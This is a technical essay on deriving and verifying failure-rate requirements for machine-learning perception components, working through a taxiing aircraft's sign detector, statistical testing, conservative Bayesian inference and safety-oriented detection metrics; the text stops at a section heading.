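The braking system's parts form a single chain, so the system fails if any part fails. Pai regards this as the most demanding case. If a second, independent detector were added and either one could raise the alert, each could miss about 1.4% of signs and the pair would still meet the limit, because 0.014 × 0.014 is about 2×10⁻⁴. This calculation would not apply to two cameras in the same fog, because they are not independent.

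Fault trees normally assign probabilities only to hardware that breaks at random. A neural network doesn't break at random, since it gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. Pai assigns it a probability anyway, reasoning that nobody knows which images the camera will deliver. The probability is the long-run share of images from the operating domain that the network gets wrong.

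### From twelve images to one

The component collects the network's answers for twelve images and confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the miss rate per image and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, for m = 7 to 12

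Here m is the number of missed images, and C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the twelve images. Since C(12, 7) = 792, the probability of exactly seven misses at a miss rate of 0.1 is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7×10⁻⁵. The term for eight misses adds 0.3×10⁻⁵ and the remaining terms add almost nothing, so the total is about 5×10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

The failure probability reaches the limit of 2×10⁻⁴ at a miss rate p of about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. This margin is smaller than it looks, because a failure takes at least seven misses and its probability therefore rises roughly with the seventh power of p. Compared with p = 0.1, the failure probability is about four times as high at 0.124 and almost 80 times as high at 0.2.

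It may seem odd that a component allowed to miss one sign in 5,000 can contain a network that misses one image in ten. The six-of-twelve rule makes up the difference, and a different rule would give a different limit. Pai considered requiring five, six or seven detections. Solving the formula for each gives:

| Detections needed | Misses that cause a failure | Highest miss rate per image |
|---|---|---|
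| 5 | 8 or more | 0.172 |
| 6 | 7 or more | 0.124 |
| 7 | 6 or more | 0.083 |

A network with a miss rate of 0.15 would pass under the five-detection rule and fail under the other two. A limit on the miss rate is therefore meaningful only when engineers state the confirmation rule with it.

This explains most of the difference between Pai's result and an earlier one for the same system. The earlier result comes from the case study that Pai adapted, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). By Pai's account, they required five detections and allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19. They calculated this limit with the Poisson distribution, an approximation that works best for rare events, but acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. Under the binomial formula, requiring five detections with a miss rate of 0.19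 leads to failure on about 4×10⁻⁴ of approaches, twice Pai's limit. Using the binomial would lower the allowed miss rate from 0.19 to 0.172, and the stricter confirmation rule accounts for the rest of the drop to 0.124.

Pai also corrects the fault tree by Dmitriev and colleagues, which listed only the unnecessary alert as a malfunction and treated a missing alert as a loss of the system. But the alert can fail to sound while every part is switched on and working, because the network didn't recognise the sign.

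If every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every right answer a loss of 0, the average loss over the operating domain is the probability of a wrong answer. The miss rate on a representative test set estimates that probability, so to meet the limit of 0.1, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing, or equivalently a recall of at least 0.9.

One of Pai's other requirements is harder to defend. It limits the share of misses within a set of twelve images to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation, which allows two misses. But even if its misses were independent, a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would miss three or more images on about 11% of approaches. If the limit applied strictly to every approach, it would reject a network that meets the safety target by a factor of four.

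### How many test images

Engineers can't observe the true miss rate, only the rate on a test set, which could be lower by luck. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to decide how large the test set must be. For n independent samples, it limits the probability that the measured rate differs from the true one by more than a tolerance ε:

P(difference > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The tolerance has to be smaller than the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, or a network that passes the test could still be over the limit. Pai takes half the gap, 0.012, and sets the right-hand side to 0.001. This gives

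n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

A network with a true miss rate above 0.112 would then have at most a one in a thousand chance of scoring 0.1 or lower. Even at 0.112, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 1×10⁻⁴, which is half the limit.

The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so setting the tolerance to the whole gap of 0.024 would reduce the requirement to about 6,600 images. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative because it holds for any distribution of errors, and Pai notes that other methods would need fewer samples. The normal approximation, for example, gives about 6,800 images for the same tolerance of 0.012 and a miss rate near 0.1.

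Pai picked 0.001 to match the order of magnitude of the safety target. However, the 0.001 is the chance that the engineers draw the wrong conclusion about the miss rate from the test, and it has no direct connection with the chance that an aircraft misses a sign.

Whether the samples are independent matters more than any of these choices. Twelve images taken seconds apart show the same sign in the same light. If each image counted as a separate sample, 2,200 approaches would be enough, but the engineers may need closer to 26,393 if images from the same approach mostly repeat each other.

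### When misses cluster

The binomial formula relies on the same assumption, which can cause larger errors there. Suppose that 1% of approaches take place in fog, and that the network misses the sign in 70% of images taken in fog and about 9.4% of other images.

| | Fog | No fog | All approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approaches | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Miss rate per image | 0.7 | 0.094 | 0.1 |
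| Approaches that fail | 88% | 0.003% | 0.9% |

The average miss rate is still 0.1, so the network meets Pai's requirement, but about 0.9% of approaches fail, which is about 44 times the limit of 2×10⁻⁴. Nearly all of the failures happen in fog. If nothing else changed, the failure rate would exceed the limit if more than about one approach in 5,300 were in fog.

The formula gives the wrong result because misses in this example predict further misses. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the fourth image would still be 10% after three misses in a row. Here, three misses in a row make it about 81% likely that the aircraft is in fog, and the chance of missing the fourth image rises to 58%.

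The fog figures are invented, but miss rates can vary this much. In *Evidence of Absence* (2026), a vehicle detector's probability of missing a reference vehicle rose from 0.04 on clean images to 0.97 under the harshest artificial noise. A test set may not reveal the problem. A random sample of 100 approaches has a 37% chance of including none in fog, in which case the engineers would probably measure a miss rate of around 0.094 and see no unusual clustering.

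An average miss rate of 0.1 means an average of 1.2 misses per approach. In the worst case, each failing approach has exactly seven misses and the others have none, so 1.2 / 7, or 17%, of approaches fail. To rule this out without assuming independence, the engineers would have to lower the limit per image to about 0.00012. Pai's requirement is more than 800 times looser than that because it assumes independence.

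A high miss rate can also be harmless if the misses are evenly spread. A network that missed every second image would have a miss rate of 0.5, but it would still detect the sign in six of twelve images and so confirm every sign. The average miss rate alone therefore cannot show whether the component meets its target.

### What the derivation can still do

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but defends the binomial model as a way to specify the requirements, not to verify them. Engineers must check the finished component on realistic, correlated images against every requirement, including the original one that it fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2×10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

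I think this is the right reply in substance, though it gives up quite a lot.

The 0.1 limit is still useful as a design target. Developers can use it early on to judge roughly how good the network has to be, and to reject one with a miss rate of 0.3 without running a full approach. But meeting the limit no longer proves that the system meets its safety target. Pai also argues that random errors are a tolerable worst case, and that any component verified against the requirements will therefore meet the safety target. The foggy network does worse than a network with random errors and the same average error rate, so the argument holds only because the requirements to verify include the one on whole taxi operations.

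Engineers therefore have to test that requirement directly, by running complete sequences of twelve images in conditions that match the operating domain and counting the signs that the component fails to confirm. For 95% confidence, this takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, compared with the 2,200 that would be enough if every image were independent.

### A limit for each condition

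Salay and colleagues offer a way to keep the derivation while dealing with fog. They also start from a target for the whole system, in their case the probability of a crash caused by a perception error, and treat it as a risk budget. They divide the budget among dangerous situations, such as turning left in front of an oncoming car. For each situation they multiply three numbers:

crash risk = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

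Exposure is how often the situation occurs, the misperception rate is how often a dangerous sequence of errors occurs in it, and the crash rate is how often such a sequence ends in a crash. If engineers don't know the crash rate, they can cautiously set it to 1. Part of the budget has to cover situations that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues point to a possible basis for this part, a catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes in the United States and leaves 0.6% uncovered.

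They then split the misperception rate by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or poor light, and weight each condition by how often it occurs. Applying this to the sign detector reveals its problem with fog. Approaches without fog use up about 0.3×10⁻⁴ of the limit, which leaves about 1.7×10⁻⁴ for the 1% of approaches in fog, so at most 1.7% of foggy approaches may fail. If misses were independent within fog, the network could miss the sign in at most about 25% of foggy images and still meet the limit, but in the example it misses 70%.

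Independence within a condition is still an assumption, and Salay and colleagues explain when it is reasonable. They treat position errors caused by rain or snow as independent from one image to the next, but not errors caused by an oncoming car's reflective paint, because the paint is the same in every image. Engineers therefore need a different formula for each condition to get from single images to sequences. Fog is probably more like the paint, since a thick patch doesn't clear between two images.

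The requirement can also limit the number of consecutive misses. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its software keeps tracking the vehicle through short gaps in detection but loses it after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1, the probability of fourteen in a row is 10⁻¹⁴. At a rate of 0.97, the highest in *Evidence of Absence*, it is about 65%. In simulations from *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps affected collisions much more than the overall share of images with a detection.

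### Safety contracts

Burton approaches the same problem from the other end, by asking what form a component's requirement should take. In symbols, the contract between assumptions and guarantees is

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

where A stands for the assumptions, G for the guarantees and M(i) for the component's output. Nobody can prove this for every possible input, so Burton asks only that the guarantees hold with a minimum probability, the acceptance criterion, whenever the assumptions do.

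Pai's requirement fits this form. The guarantee is that the component confirms the sign, and the acceptance criterion is 0.9998. The assumptions are that the camera works and is properly calibrated and mounted, that nothing in view could be mistaken for a "no entry" sign, that the images arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that preprocessing doesn't distort them.

Burton's guarantees can also go beyond an average by limiting the number of successive errors or requiring errors to be spread equally across types of input. The foggy network would meet a limit on its average miss rate but fail a requirement for equal rates in fog and clear air. Burton doesn't derive the numbers, and leaves showing that the requirements are the right ones outside the paper's scope. Pai's method supplies a number, and the contract sets out the conditions that must accompany it.

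Engineers could also add "no fog" to the assumptions. The component would then fail on about 3×10⁻⁵ of the approaches that the contract covers, well within the limit. Some approaches would still take place in fog, so another part of the system would have to recognise it and tell the crew not to rely on the detector.

Durand and colleagues consider a similar restriction for their runway detector. Like Pai, they take its limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach from a fault tree, but they estimate the detector's failure probability in simulation instead of converting the limit into a miss rate with a binomial formula. A search program picks informative test cases from a simulated operating domain, fits a model of where the detector fails, and weights the failures by how often each condition occurs. They stopped the search early, after 33 rounds, to have an example of a failed requirement. The estimate was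 5.8×10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. They suggest, as one remedy, switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performs well enough.

This avoids assuming that errors are independent, but the result can't be compared directly with a limit per approach. The example varies the distance to the runway and the angle of descent and checks the detector at individual points, so the result is closer to the share of positions at which the detector fails than to the share of approaches on which it fails. To make the comparison, the engineers would still have to specify how many detector failures during an approach make that approach a failure.

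### False alarms

Pai's derivation covers only approaches on which a sign is present, so the only possible error is missing it. A network that classified every red sign as a "no entry" sign could satisfy all the requirements, even though it would raise false alerts throughout the airport. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be" and suggests a model with more than two outcomes per image as a next step.

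False alarms also affect the choice of confirmation rule. Suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in 10% of images that contain none, with errors again independent between images. It would confirm a sign that isn't there on 0.005% of occasions if the rule requires seven detections, 0.05% if it requires six, and 0.43% if it requires five. Requiring five detections instead of seven roughly doubles the network's allowed miss rate, but makes false confirmations about 86 times as frequent.

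A low miss rate can hide many false alarms. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) discusses an earlier laboratory study of a rule for stopping a robot near people. In images of the one participant, the rule missed no dangerous cases but raised a false alarm in 65% of frames. It considered only how far the person was to the side, not how far ahead, so it treated distant people as if they were in the way. For an aircraft, the fault tree already lists the unnecessary alert as a malfunction, so false confirmations need their own limit. Any share of the 2×10⁻⁴ given to them leaves less for missed signs.

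## Statistical testing: how much evidence a low failure rate needs

The sign detector from the previous section may fail to confirm signs on at most one in 5,000 approaches (2×10⁻⁴). Completing 5,000 test approaches without a failure isn't enough to show that it meets this limit, because a detector whose true failure rate was exactly at the limit would pass the same test 37% of the time.

### Trials without a failure

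If a component fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers want a test that a component at the limit would rarely pass by luck. For 95% confidence, they set that chance to at most 5% and solve for n:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p = 2×10⁻⁴ takes 14,978 trials without a failure (2.9957 / 0.00020002, rounded up). For 99% confidence, it takes 23,024. At 95% confidence, the number of trials is roughly 3/p, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

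The 95% confidence level means that a component whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that this particular component meets the limit. The bound is one-sided because users have no interest in how confident they can be that the failure rate is above some value, as *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) points out.

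A component that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 14,978 trials without a failure. If its rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Developers therefore have to aim well below the limit or plan for a longer test that tolerates some failures.

Whether statistical testing is practical depends mostly on the target failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. It was allowed to fail on one demand in 1,000 because there were other protections if it failed, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this rate with high confidence. Demonstrating it at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials. A target of 10⁻⁹, which aviation uses for catastrophic failures, would take about three billion, and Littlewood and Strigini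 accept that nobody can demonstrate such a rate before a system enters service.

### When a failure occurs

One failure doesn't prove that the component exceeds its limit, but it raises the number of trials needed. The engineers now need a 5% or smaller chance of seeing either no failures or one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Failures in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 2×10⁻⁴ |
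|---|---|
| 0 | 14,978 |
| 1 | about 23,700 |
| 2 | about 31,500 |
| 3 | about 38,800 |

If one failure occurs in 14,978 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.2×10⁻⁴, so the component hasn't met the requirement. If the engineers then run another 8,700 trials and use the second row of the table, a component exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. They should choose the number of trials and allowed failures in advance, or use a method that accounts for the added trials.

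Another approach is to fix the fault and start again from zero. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) lists this as a requirement of the mathematical models, but restarting can be too lenient. If the fixes don't help, a component at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes an earlier finding by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep counting the failure and assume the fix changed nothing. Even that may not be cautious enough for a learned component, because retraining can introduce errors on inputs that the old version handled correctly.

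### Comparing two components

Suppose component A fails 3 times in 10,000 trials and component B fails 8 times in another 10,000. B's measured failure rate is almost three times A's. If the two were equally reliable, each of the 11 failures would be equally likely to come from either, like 11 tosses of a coin. The chance of three or fewer heads is 232/2,048, or 11.3%. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.23. Equally reliable components would produce a gap at least this large in nearly a quarter of such tests, so this test does not establish that A is more reliable. A's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from a sixteenth of B's to 1.6 times B's.

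The same data can still show that B exceeds the limit of 2×10⁻⁴. A component at that limit would fail about twice in 10,000 trials, and would fail eight or more times, as B did, in 0.1% of tests. It would fail three or more times in 32% of tests, so A's three failures don't settle whether A meets the limit. B fails the requirement and A's result is undecided, but this doesn't establish that A is better than B.

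Running both components on the same cases prevents either from getting an easier set by luck. Cases that both pass or both fail don't favour either component, so the comparison uses only the cases where their results differ. If B fails all three cases that A fails and five more, the split is 5 to 0 in A's favour and the p-value falls to 0.06. If A and B have no failures in common, the split is 8 to 3 and the p-value stays at 0.23.

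If A and B each ran 20,000 trials at the same measured rates, A would fail 6 and B would fail 16. The p-value would be 0.052 if they were tested on separate cases. If they were tested on the same cases and B failed every case that A failed, B alone would fail 10 cases and A alone would fail none, and the p-value would be 0.002. Using the same cases also lets engineers inspect what made the components differ.

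### When past trials don't predict the next one

These calculations treat trials as a Bernoulli process, in which each trial is independent and has the same probability of failure. Daniels and Tudor argue that software rarely behaves this way. In one of their examples, a program adds 1 to a counter on every run. It works for 65,535 runs, then is certain to fail on the next because the counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

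Littlewood and Strigini reply that testing a date-dependent program without sampling the dates on which it will run is a textbook mistake, not a reason to give up statistical evidence. The Bernoulli model seems plausible for a reactor protection system, since demands on it may be a year apart. Other models exist for systems that carry information from one run to the next. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise argues that the examples don't satisfy the conditions for using the model.

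The reply is sound, but engineers still have to justify the model for each system. For the sign detector, counting whole approaches deals with the dependence between images, but the approaches may also be dependent if many take place on the same day.

### The operational profile

Trials also have to resemble actual use. An operational profile records how often each kind of input or situation occurs in use. A failure rate depends on this profile as well as on the component, which is why the taxiing aircraft in the opening section had different failure rates at a daytime airport and a night-time one.

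*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an old study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Testers looking for faults choose difficult inputs, so the share of these inputs that cause failures isn't the failure rate in use.

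Zhao also reports an example from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading tasks and 55.2% on another. A user with four tasks of the first kind for every one of the second could expect a failure rate of about 16%. If the proportions were reversed, the expected rate would be about 38%.

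Engineers can correct for a mismatch if they know the profile. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes reweighting test results by how often each class of situation occurs. Suppose the sign detector fails on 50 of 5,000 test approaches in fog and on none of 5,000 in clear air, a raw failure rate of 0.5%. If only 1% of real approaches are in fog, the weighted estimate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 1×10⁻⁴, half the limit. At an airport with fog on 5% of approaches, it would be 5×10⁻⁴.

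Reweighting corrects the estimate but doesn't remove its uncertainty. Five thousand clear approaches without a failure show only that the failure rate in clear air is below about 6×10⁻⁴. Since 99% of real approaches are in clear air, failures there could still be enough on their own to put the overall rate above the limit.

The profile is also uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language model agents, estimates it from a usage log with the imprecise Dirichlet model. This model gives a range for each situation's share. If one of 100 logged approaches was in fog, a common setting of the model puts fog's share between about 1% and 2.9%. The detector's weighted estimate then ranges from 1×10⁻⁴ to 2.9×10⁻⁴, so it could be below or above the limit. In this case, a longer usage log would be more useful than extra test approaches in fog.

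### Filling the gaps between test inputs

A test set covers only a tiny share of possible inputs, and a small change to an image can change a network's answer. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, therefore combine the operational profile with local robustness, meaning how often the network stays correct when an input changes slightly. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

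probability of misclassification = Σ (cell's share of use) × (failure probability within the cell)

They estimate each cell's share of use by smoothing the distribution of the collected data. They estimate each cell's failure probability by sampling inputs from the cell and counting the wrong answers. The cells must be small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct answer, so their size depends on the smallest distance between known inputs with different labels.

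In the main worked example, a network classifies points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The failure probability is 0.0030 when all cells are weighted equally and 0.0049 when they are weighted by the profile. The second figure is higher because the network tends to fail near the boundary between the classes, where many of the inputs lie.

Images have too many possible cells to check them all, so Dong and colleagues first compress the images to a few dimensions to estimate the profile, then test a sample of small regions around known images. They applied this method to a simulated underwater robot and a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs. Training the networks to resist small disturbances improved the underwater robot's estimated reliability, but the ground vehicle's result showed that such training can also harm reliability. That vehicle's average precision, a standard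 detection score, had dropped from 0.98 to nearly 0.81.

The weakest step is the treatment of cells that contain no labelled data. Dong and colleagues take the network's most common answer in such a cell as the correct one. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell, the method therefore counts it as perfect there. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions, which are the regions that matter most for safety.

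In the worked example, the ordinary test error was 0.018, almost four times the model's estimate of 0.0049. This gap also needs explaining, because both figures should estimate the same probability if the test points came from the same profile. The model's upper confidence bound of 0.004899 is given to four significant figures, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the method chose the wrong labels.

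### Adding evidence from operation

Test results also leave out the use of a component outside its intended conditions and the component's ability to flag its own doubtful answers. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) combines these effects in one calculation. In its example, a car must recognise stop signs in Germany, and the probability of missing one without a warning must be below 0.002 with 99.99% confidence. In a test of 100,000 images with stop signs, this requires fewer than 149 misses, although 200 misses would be a rate of exactly 0.002.

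They then adjust the failure rate that testing may show:

| Consideration added | Allowed failure rate in testing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of use is outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 |
| The component flags at least 30% of its misses | 0.0021 |
| Satellite positioning detects about half of out-of-scope use | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% of test labels are wrong | 0.0015 |

Each row includes the ones above it, and the allowed rate applies to the upper confidence bound, not to the raw share of misses. Kläs and colleagues assume the component always fails outside its intended conditions, because nobody can test all of them. They also assume every wrong label hides a real miss. Label errors alone would cut the allowed number of misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64.

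The calculation makes improvements easy to compare. For example, better labels could help as much as a substantially better network. But the 99.99% confidence is less reliable than it looks, because the out-of-scope rate of 0.05% depends partly on expert judgement. If the car could not detect out-of-scope use and the rate were 0.2%, such use alone would account for the whole target failure rate, even if the network missed no signs within its intended conditions.

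### CUBICS: one estimate for each situation

A single failure rate can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation, as the fog example showed. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) present a method that keeps a separate estimate for every combination of conditions, such as rain at night. The data can come from a component in shadow mode, which processes real inputs without controlling anything.

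For each situation, CUBICS counts successes and failures and adds a small amount of prior evidence, normally equal to one success and one failure. With r successes and s failures, the estimates are

expected success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

When the situation is uncertain, the system divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. With an 80% chance of rain and a 20% chance of dry weather, one failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. CUBICS then weights the estimate for each situation by how often that situation occurs to get an overall estimate.

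Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles with eight situations and known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates and stayed more uncertain for rare situations. They then tested YOLOv12, an object detector, on driving images from the BDD100K dataset. The results for detecting people were:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
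| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 does not show the result in fog. Combining the situations with CUBICS gave the same overall recall but 21.4 times the uncertainty, because CUBICS also accounts for the lack of data in rare situations and uncertainty about how often they occur. The matching recall does not independently confirm the pooled figure, since the situation weights came from the same dataset. A region with more fog would need different weights.

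Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk as a case where recall appears adequate but more testing is needed. Recall seems worse than that, because if the 22 people are independent cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 45%, entirely below the pooled figure. More data would still help, especially if several of those people appeared in the same few images.

Prior assumptions matter most where data are scarce. Changing the prior success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the expected recall in fog from 0.217 to 0.283, but barely changed the result for clear days. The data included only one case of a truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. CUBICS gave an expected recall of 0.333 with an uncertainty of 0.667, so the estimate came mostly from the prior.

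Mislabelled conditions can also hide a weakness. When Herd and colleagues moved results from clear days into the fog category, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved. Finer categories would separate more conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly, leaving fewer cases in each. The method also counts a missed distant pedestrian the same as a missed nearby one, and it can't estimate performance in situations that nobody has listed.

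### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a component before the final test. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the component meets its failure-rate limit, but the method requires a complete prior, which is hard to justify.

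Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement of prior belief, not a full prior distribution. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result for the safety claim.

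For the sign detector, suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴ and wants 95% confidence that it is below 2×10⁻⁴. In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁴ with probability θ and just above 2×10⁻⁴ otherwise. These are the two values that testing has most trouble telling apart. After n trials without a failure, the confidence is

θ(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ / [θ(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − 0.0002)ⁿ]

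| Confidence before testing | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 29,400 |
| 80% | about 15,600 |
| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

Salako and Muhammad show that two priors can agree on the stated beliefs yet require very different amounts of testing. They ask how many demands a program must handle without a failure to have about a 99% chance of handling the next 46. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the program needs 4,602. With a conservative prior that keeps only a few of the uniform prior's probabilities, it needs 46,861. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. With some partial priors, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

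One objection is that the result depends too heavily on the prior. In the table above, raising the initial confidence from 50% to 90% cuts the required testing by almost three quarters, and at 95% the assessor doesn't need to test at all. Salako and Muhammad concede that partial priors strongly influence the result when the reliability target is extremely high.

They reply that the method limits the assessor to beliefs that the evidence can support, then assumes the worst case those beliefs allow. It also shows how much the beliefs affect the result, so a reviewer can ask why the initial confidence is 90% and see what happens at 50%. This defence is reasonable for the sign detector, because engineers can run enough trials to overcome a sceptical prior, but it is much weaker for a target of 10⁻⁹. If an assessor begins with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰, a million trials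 without a failure raise the worst-case confidence that it is below 10⁻⁹ to only 90.01%.

The initial confidence therefore needs its own evidence. Dong and colleagues suggest that their reliability model could supply it, but the result would depend on the model's assumptions about unlabelled cells. The tests may also not be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative approach to such tests, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result.

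## Benchmarks and simulation: which component metrics track collisions

The tests in the previous section counted failures, which requires a definition of failure. Failure is harder to define for a detector that draws boxes around vehicles and people, because almost every box is slightly wrong and some errors matter far more than others.

Intersection over union, the usual measure of fit, divides the space that the predicted and true boxes share by the space they cover together, so it can give two errors the same score even when one is more dangerous. Suppose a truck 8 m long is directly ahead of a car, with its rear 10 m away. Two detectors get its length right, but one places the rear at 9 m and the other at 11 m. Each predicted box overlaps the true box by 7 m and spans 9 m together with it, so both detectors score 7/9, or 0.78. A car that relies on the first detector will at worst brake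 a little early, while a car that relies on the second may plan to use a metre of road that the truck occupies.

The standard benchmark scores don't separate these two errors either. A detector gives each box a confidence value, and lowering the cut-off finds more real objects but lets in more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one type of object, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over all types. nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, has its own score, the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) writes as

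NDS = ½ · [mAP + average of (1 − min(1, error))]

The average covers position, orientation and other errors in the boxes that match a real object. The position error is the distance between the centres of the two boxes, and it is 1 m for both detectors.

### How the USC score works

In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) require that a predicted box, as seen from the car, cover the whole object and be no farther away than the object. They argue that if both conditions hold, the planner will react at least as safely as it would to the object's true position. Their score, USC ("uncompromising spatial constraints"), measures how close a box comes to meeting both conditions.

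**Coverage** is the share of the true box that the predicted box covers when both are projected onto a flat image, as a camera on the car would see them. The box at 9 m looks larger than the truck and hides it completely, so its coverage is 1. The box at 11 m looks 10/11 as wide and 10/11 as tall as the truck, so its coverage is (10/11)², or about 0.83.

**Distance.** Coverage alone isn't enough, because a box that is much too far away can still hide the truck if it is also much too large. The score therefore compares distances from above at three points: the nearest point of each box and the left and right corners that face the car. For each point, divide the true distance by the predicted distance and cap the result at 1. If the three ratios are a, b and c, then

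distance ratio = [min(1, a) · min(1, b) · min(1, c)]^(1/3)

The box at 9 m gets 1 and the box at 11 m gets about 0.91.

The USC score is coverage times the distance ratio, which is 1 for the box at 9 m and about 0.75 for the box at 11 m.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, a 2026 follow-up by the same group, gives this formula with "max" instead of "min". With "max", the box at 11 m would lose nothing for distance and the box at 9 m would get a ratio of about 1.11, which is the opposite of what the score is meant to do. This must be a misprint, because in the accompanying text the ratio levels off at 1 when no point is farther away than its true counterpart, and the original definition also caps it at 1.

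A detector could get a perfect USC by placing every box just in front of the bumper, and the car would never move. USC also covers only boxes that match a real object, so missing a pedestrian altogether doesn't lower it. Liao and colleagues therefore average USC over the types of object and combine the result with NDS, which does register misses and false alarms:

NDS-USC = ½ · (NDS + average USC)

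The USC score ignores the type of object the detector reports, on the reasoning that a car should avoid hitting anything. This is sensible for the next half-second, but less so for predicting where the object will go. If the detector mistakes a pedestrian for a post, the detection may still get a perfect score, even though the pedestrian could step into the road.

### Different scores, different rankings

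For objects within 10 m of the car, Liao and colleagues found that the camera-based detector PGD scored higher than another camera-based detector, FCOS3D, on both mAP and NDS but had a lower average USC. The ranking of two detectors that use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, reversed similarly. The gap between camera and lidar detectors was also much smaller under USC than under the standard scores, since USC doesn't penalise boxes that are too large or too near.

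*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* repeated the comparison with nine detectors. PGD and BEVFusion, which combines cameras with lidar, did well on the standard scores but less well on USC. The paper also compared PGD with PETR, another camera-based detector, after both had received the same kind of safety-oriented training. PETR scored higher on NDS (52.4 to 48.9), but PGD scored higher on NDS-USC (65.3 to 64.7) because its boxes had a better average USC (0.817 to 0.770).

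A team could therefore pick a different detector depending on which score it uses. The reversals don't show which detector is safer, and finding out requires comparing the scores with collisions.

### A pedestrian in a car park

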